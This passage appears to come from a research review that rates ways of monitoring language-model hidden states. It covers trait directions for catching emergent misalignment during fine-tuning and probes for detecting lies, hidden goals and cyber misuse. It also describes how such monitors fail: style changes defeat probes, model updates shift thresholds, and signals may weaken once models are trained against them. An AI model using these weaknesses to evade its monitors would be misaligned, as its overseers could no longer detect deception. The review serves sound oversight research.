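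The results for Gemma are much weaker. Manson stresses that the honest prompt went from no significant difference (p = 0.555) to a significant one (p = 0.048) after the ambiguous replies were dropped. But 60 of the 63 remaining replies had the same label, so the comparison depends on the other three. The study also ran 20 main tests without correcting for their number, and about one in 20 would fall below 0.05 by chance even if there were no real effects.

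The measure does poorly on the five tests:

- The code is public, but the paper gives two different formulas for curvature, and its list of symbols defines surface area without any curvature. Adding a length to a curvature also makes the result depend on scale, because doubling every hidden state doubles the first and halves the second.
- The sign is mostly consistent, but it is the opposite of what the theory suggests. Manson expects deception to produce complex paths, yet the more open replies had the larger areas.
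- Manson divided the area by the length of the reply, which removes only an effect proportional to length. All the prompts concern the same subject.
- There is no baseline. The labels came from models that read the replies, so no internal measure could have beaten reading the text. Manson also predicts that linear probes would fail on such cases, but did not train one.
- There is no detection threshold, AUROC or false-alarm rate.

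The LLaMA result is therefore evidence that surface area varies with the kind of reply a small model writes, but not that surface area detects deception.

### Movement along named directions

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, can make it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects, which researchers call emergent misalignment. *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) tried to detect it from the hidden states of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

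They chose seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), sycophancy and confidence. Before fine-tuning, they found a direction for each trait. For harmlessness, they gave the model five instructions to be safe and five that removed its safety constraints, and paired each instruction with 30 questions. The direction runs from the average last-token hidden state under the unsafe instructions to the average under the safe ones.

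During fine-tuning, they ran 115 neutral prompts through each checkpoint and measured how far the average hidden state had moved along each direction:

Δs = (h̄ₖ − h̄₀) · d

Here h̄₀ is the average before fine-tuning, h̄ₖ is the average at checkpoint k, and d is the trait's direction, scaled to length 1. For each model, a predictor trained on other fine-tuning runs used the seven numbers to estimate the share of misaligned answers. A checkpoint counted as dangerous if GPT-4o graded more than 6% of its answers as misaligned.

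The test used 468 checkpoints (217 dangerous and 251 safe) from 36 runs on three datasets that the predictors had not seen. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, gave the best results.

| Input and type of predictor | Dangerous checkpoints missed | False alarms | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven traits, random forest | 4 | 5 | 0.989 |
| Seven traits, boosted trees | 5 | 29 | 0.983 |
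| Seven traits, linear | 36 | 53 | 0.936 |
| Seven main directions of change, linear | 39 | 5 | 0.957 |
| One "evil" direction, linear | 8 | 64 | 0.939 |
| Distance moved in any direction, random forest | 52 | 5 | 0.959 |
| Training loss, random forest | 102 | 40 | 0.763 |

The choice of traits mattered. The random forest missed 43.9% of the dangerous checkpoints when it used seven random directions, and 36.9% when it used seven directions for unrelated qualities such as humour and formality.

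The results also depended on the type of predictor. With a linear predictor, the traits did worse overall than the seven main directions of change, which can be found without choosing any traits. The random forest, which Nghiem and colleagues present as their representative predictor, gave fewer false alarms than boosted trees, but that might not hold on new data.

A matched experiment on extreme-sports advice provides the best evidence that the monitor detects more than ordinary change from fine-tuning. Nghiem and colleagues fine-tuned each model on dangerous replies, and separately on harmless replies to the same prompts. In LLaMA, harmless training moved the hidden states 72% as far as dangerous training, but the predicted misalignment was only 21% as high. Across all four models, the monitors missed 6.2% of the dangerous checkpoints and raised false alarms on 0.9% of the safe ones.

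The held-out datasets were less varied than one might expect from the number of checkpoints. All the dangerous runs in the main test involved risky financial advice or subtly wrong professional advice, and the predictors had been trained on bad medical advice. When a later analysis excluded all harmful-advice datasets from training, the miss rate was 7.6%. It rose to 68% when the extreme-sports data was also removed, so the monitor needs examples of dangerous training, though not necessarily of the kind it has to detect.

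The monitor also needs recalibration when the set-up changes. The main runs used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. When all the weights were trained instead, the AUROC was still 0.92 to 0.93, but the old threshold missed about 22% of the dangerous checkpoints. On a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the random forest missed every dangerous checkpoint before recalibration and 16.4% after. If the model was already misaligned at the start, recalibration did not make the monitor reliable.

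The alarm gives little advance warning. Of 24 dangerous runs, it came before the model crossed the 6% line in four, at the same checkpoint in 16, and afterwards in four. It is mainly useful for deciding when to run a test of the model's behaviour that takes more resources.

### Spread and direction

Effective rank and intrinsic dimension describe how spread out a set of hidden states is, while the trait monitor measures where the set has moved. If fine-tuning added the same vector to every hidden state, intrinsic dimension, directness and centred effective rank would not change, but the trait scores could change a lot. If the hidden states instead spread out evenly around the same average, effective rank could rise while the trait scores stayed at zero.

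A scalar measure of shape, such as rank, cannot identify which property of the model has changed. Rotating the whole cloud of hidden states does not change its rank, so the rank can be the same whether the leading direction relates to honesty or to punctuation.

Distance alone is not a reliable measure of misalignment either. Two of Nghiem and colleagues' LLaMA runs moved equally far along the main axis of change, but 4.0% of the answers were misaligned in one and 29.2% in the other. The full set of seven trait scores distinguished the two runs.

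However, a direction's name is only as reliable as the examples used to find the direction. In LLaMA and Gemma, harmless training on maths problems moved the hidden states in almost the same direction as training on bad medical advice, but less far. Movement away from "harmlessness" is therefore a reason to test a model's behaviour, but it doesn't prove that the model has become harmful.

### Probes trained on lies and misuse

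Linear probes also use labelled directions, and their results on deception are mixed. *Rift* (2026) trained one on true and false answers about 12 facts in one subject, then tested it on other subjects. The AUROC was 1.0 for every pairing of training and test subjects among geography, science and history. But the lies shared a template, and according to the paper, the probe may have learned the template instead of deception.

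In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) found that linear probes can pick up spurious correlations and flag honest answers as deceptive even in simple cases. A single general-purpose probe raised AUROC by only 0.032. Using the best probe for each type of deception raised it by 0.108, but the researchers chose those probes after seeing the results.

A change in style can defeat a probe. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) cites work by Kumar in which a change of style reduced the performance of probes on 27-billion-parameter models to chance. Adding varied styles to the probes' training data restored nearly perfect detection, so the information was still in the hidden states. The paper also describes a 2025 experiment with probes trained on models that had been told to lie. These probes worked on one model that lied without instruction but failed on another.

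Larger probes trained on more varied data do better. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) collected 163,016 conversations, half of which contain a statement that the model should be able to identify as false. They balanced the two halves and controlled for length and number of messages. Their strongest probe is a small transformer that reads several layers and many tokens.

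To monitor an agent, they add a question after each action, such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?", and compare the probe's score for the answer "No" with its score for "Yes". This comparison cancels out much of the effect that the particular text has on the scores, as does the fix Yeats and colleagues devised for numerical answers.

On two sets of tasks in which some agents had secret instructions, the probes had AUROCs of 0.987 and 0.980, compared with 0.977 and 0.976 for the best text monitors that read only actions. This gain is small. Hollinsworth and colleagues also used a more specific question for the second set because the long tasks otherwise produced false alarms, but an overseer would not always know which question to ask.

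Their test of hidden goals is more impressive. Two models denied having a particular goal in the same words, but one of them was lying, so a monitor that reads only the denial can't do better than chance. The probe had an AUROC of 0.995, and at a threshold set on other data it caught 94% of the lies and flagged 3% of the honest denials.

Misuse by users is easier to detect, since the evidence is often in the text. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, built a small recurrent probe for a model from the company Reflection AI. It detected 93.1% of the harmful passages in unseen agent conversations, compared with 72.7% for a text monitor. The threshold allowed alarms on at most 5% of harmless validation conversations. Since the labels came from a language model that read the text at length, this result shows that the probe is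 a good substitute for careful reading and uses less compute. It does not show that the probe can detect misuse that is hidden from a careful reader of the text.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) similarly reports that probes complement text classifiers for detecting cyber misuse of Google's Gemini models, but that changes in the data remain a difficult problem for both.

Routine model updates can make a probe unreliable. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) found that harmless updates changed the false-alarm rate at a fixed threshold but barely changed AUROC, so checking AUROC after an update missed most of these failures. Re-estimating the false-alarm rate on a trusted set of harmless prompts caught most of them and requires no examples of harm.

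### Ratings for four uses

In the table, "yes" means a measure is reliable enough to act on, for example by looking more closely at a model. "Partly" means it is useful only alongside stronger evidence, and a dash means there is too little evidence to judge.

| Measure | Checking measurements | Diagnosing training | Flagging doubtful answers | Detecting deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vector length | Yes | Partly | – | – |
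| Average cosine | Yes | Partly | – | – |
| Effective rank, RankMe, matrix entropy | Yes | Partly | No | – |
| Intrinsic dimension | Partly | – | Partly | – |
| Directness, curvature, surface area | – | – | No | No |
| LLM-Check hidden score | – | – | Partly | – |
| Movement along trait directions | – | Yes, once calibrated | – | – |
| Linear probes | Partly | – | Partly | Partly |
| Larger trained probes | – | – | Partly | Yes, once calibrated |

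**Checking measurements.** Vector length, average cosine and the rank measures are good for checking whether a result comes from a few long tokens, an outlier dimension or a shared mean. This is easier than inferring what the model believes, because the researcher only has to describe the cloud of hidden states. Intrinsic dimension can reveal clusters of repeated words, but only if the researcher varies the number of neighbours. A linear probe can show that a low-rank cloud still encodes some property, but a failed probe doesn't prove that the property is absent.

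One could object that none of this oversees an AI system. It does so only indirectly, by helping researchers avoid building monitors on artefacts.

Vector length, average cosine and the rank measures are only partly reliable for diagnosing training. They can give some indication of the kind of damage, but rank and cosine can each rise or fall when a model is damaged, and Wang's geometric alarm went off in every healthy run. Trait directions are reliable enough, but only for supervised fine-tuning in a set-up like the one used for calibration. They beat several baselines on unseen datasets.

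The best objection to the low rating for rank is that Wang tested it on damage that loss detects easily. Loss is less reliable for emergent misalignment, where training loss missed 47% of Nghiem and colleagues' dangerous checkpoints. That is a good reason to measure the model's internals, but their main comparison doesn't include a rank measure. Computing effective rank and RankMe on the same checkpoints would show whether they help detect emergent misalignment.

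For flagging doubtful answers, the rank measures and directness rate "no" because they fail the tests on length and subject. The LLM-Check hidden score and trained probes rate "partly" because they keep some signal within a subject but lose much of it across subjects. Intrinsic dimension also rates "partly" because its good results were not controlled for length.

In *Detection Without Correction* (2026), output probabilities detected hallucinations better than probes did in every model with more than 410 million parameters. But the probes' signal was available before the model wrote its first word, when the answer had no output probabilities yet. A system could use this signal to send a question to a person or a stronger model, which would be useful even if the probe responds only to the question's difficulty.

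**Detecting deception.** *Curved Inference II* is the only direct attempt here to detect deception from shape alone, and it fails most of the five tests. Linear probes rate "partly" because they can work very well on one kind of lie but fail when the style or the model changes. The larger probes rate "yes" because their tests controlled for length, and they worked on new kinds of task and matched or beat text monitors.

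The lies in these datasets are staged, so a probe may miss deception that a model develops by itself. A probe's failure to detect deception should therefore never be enough to clear a model. Geometric measures have the same problem, because researchers need known cases of deception to test any measure. The hidden-goal result does show that a probe trained mostly on staged contradictions can detect a lie that the text doesn't reveal. Any of these signals may weaken once models are trained against it.
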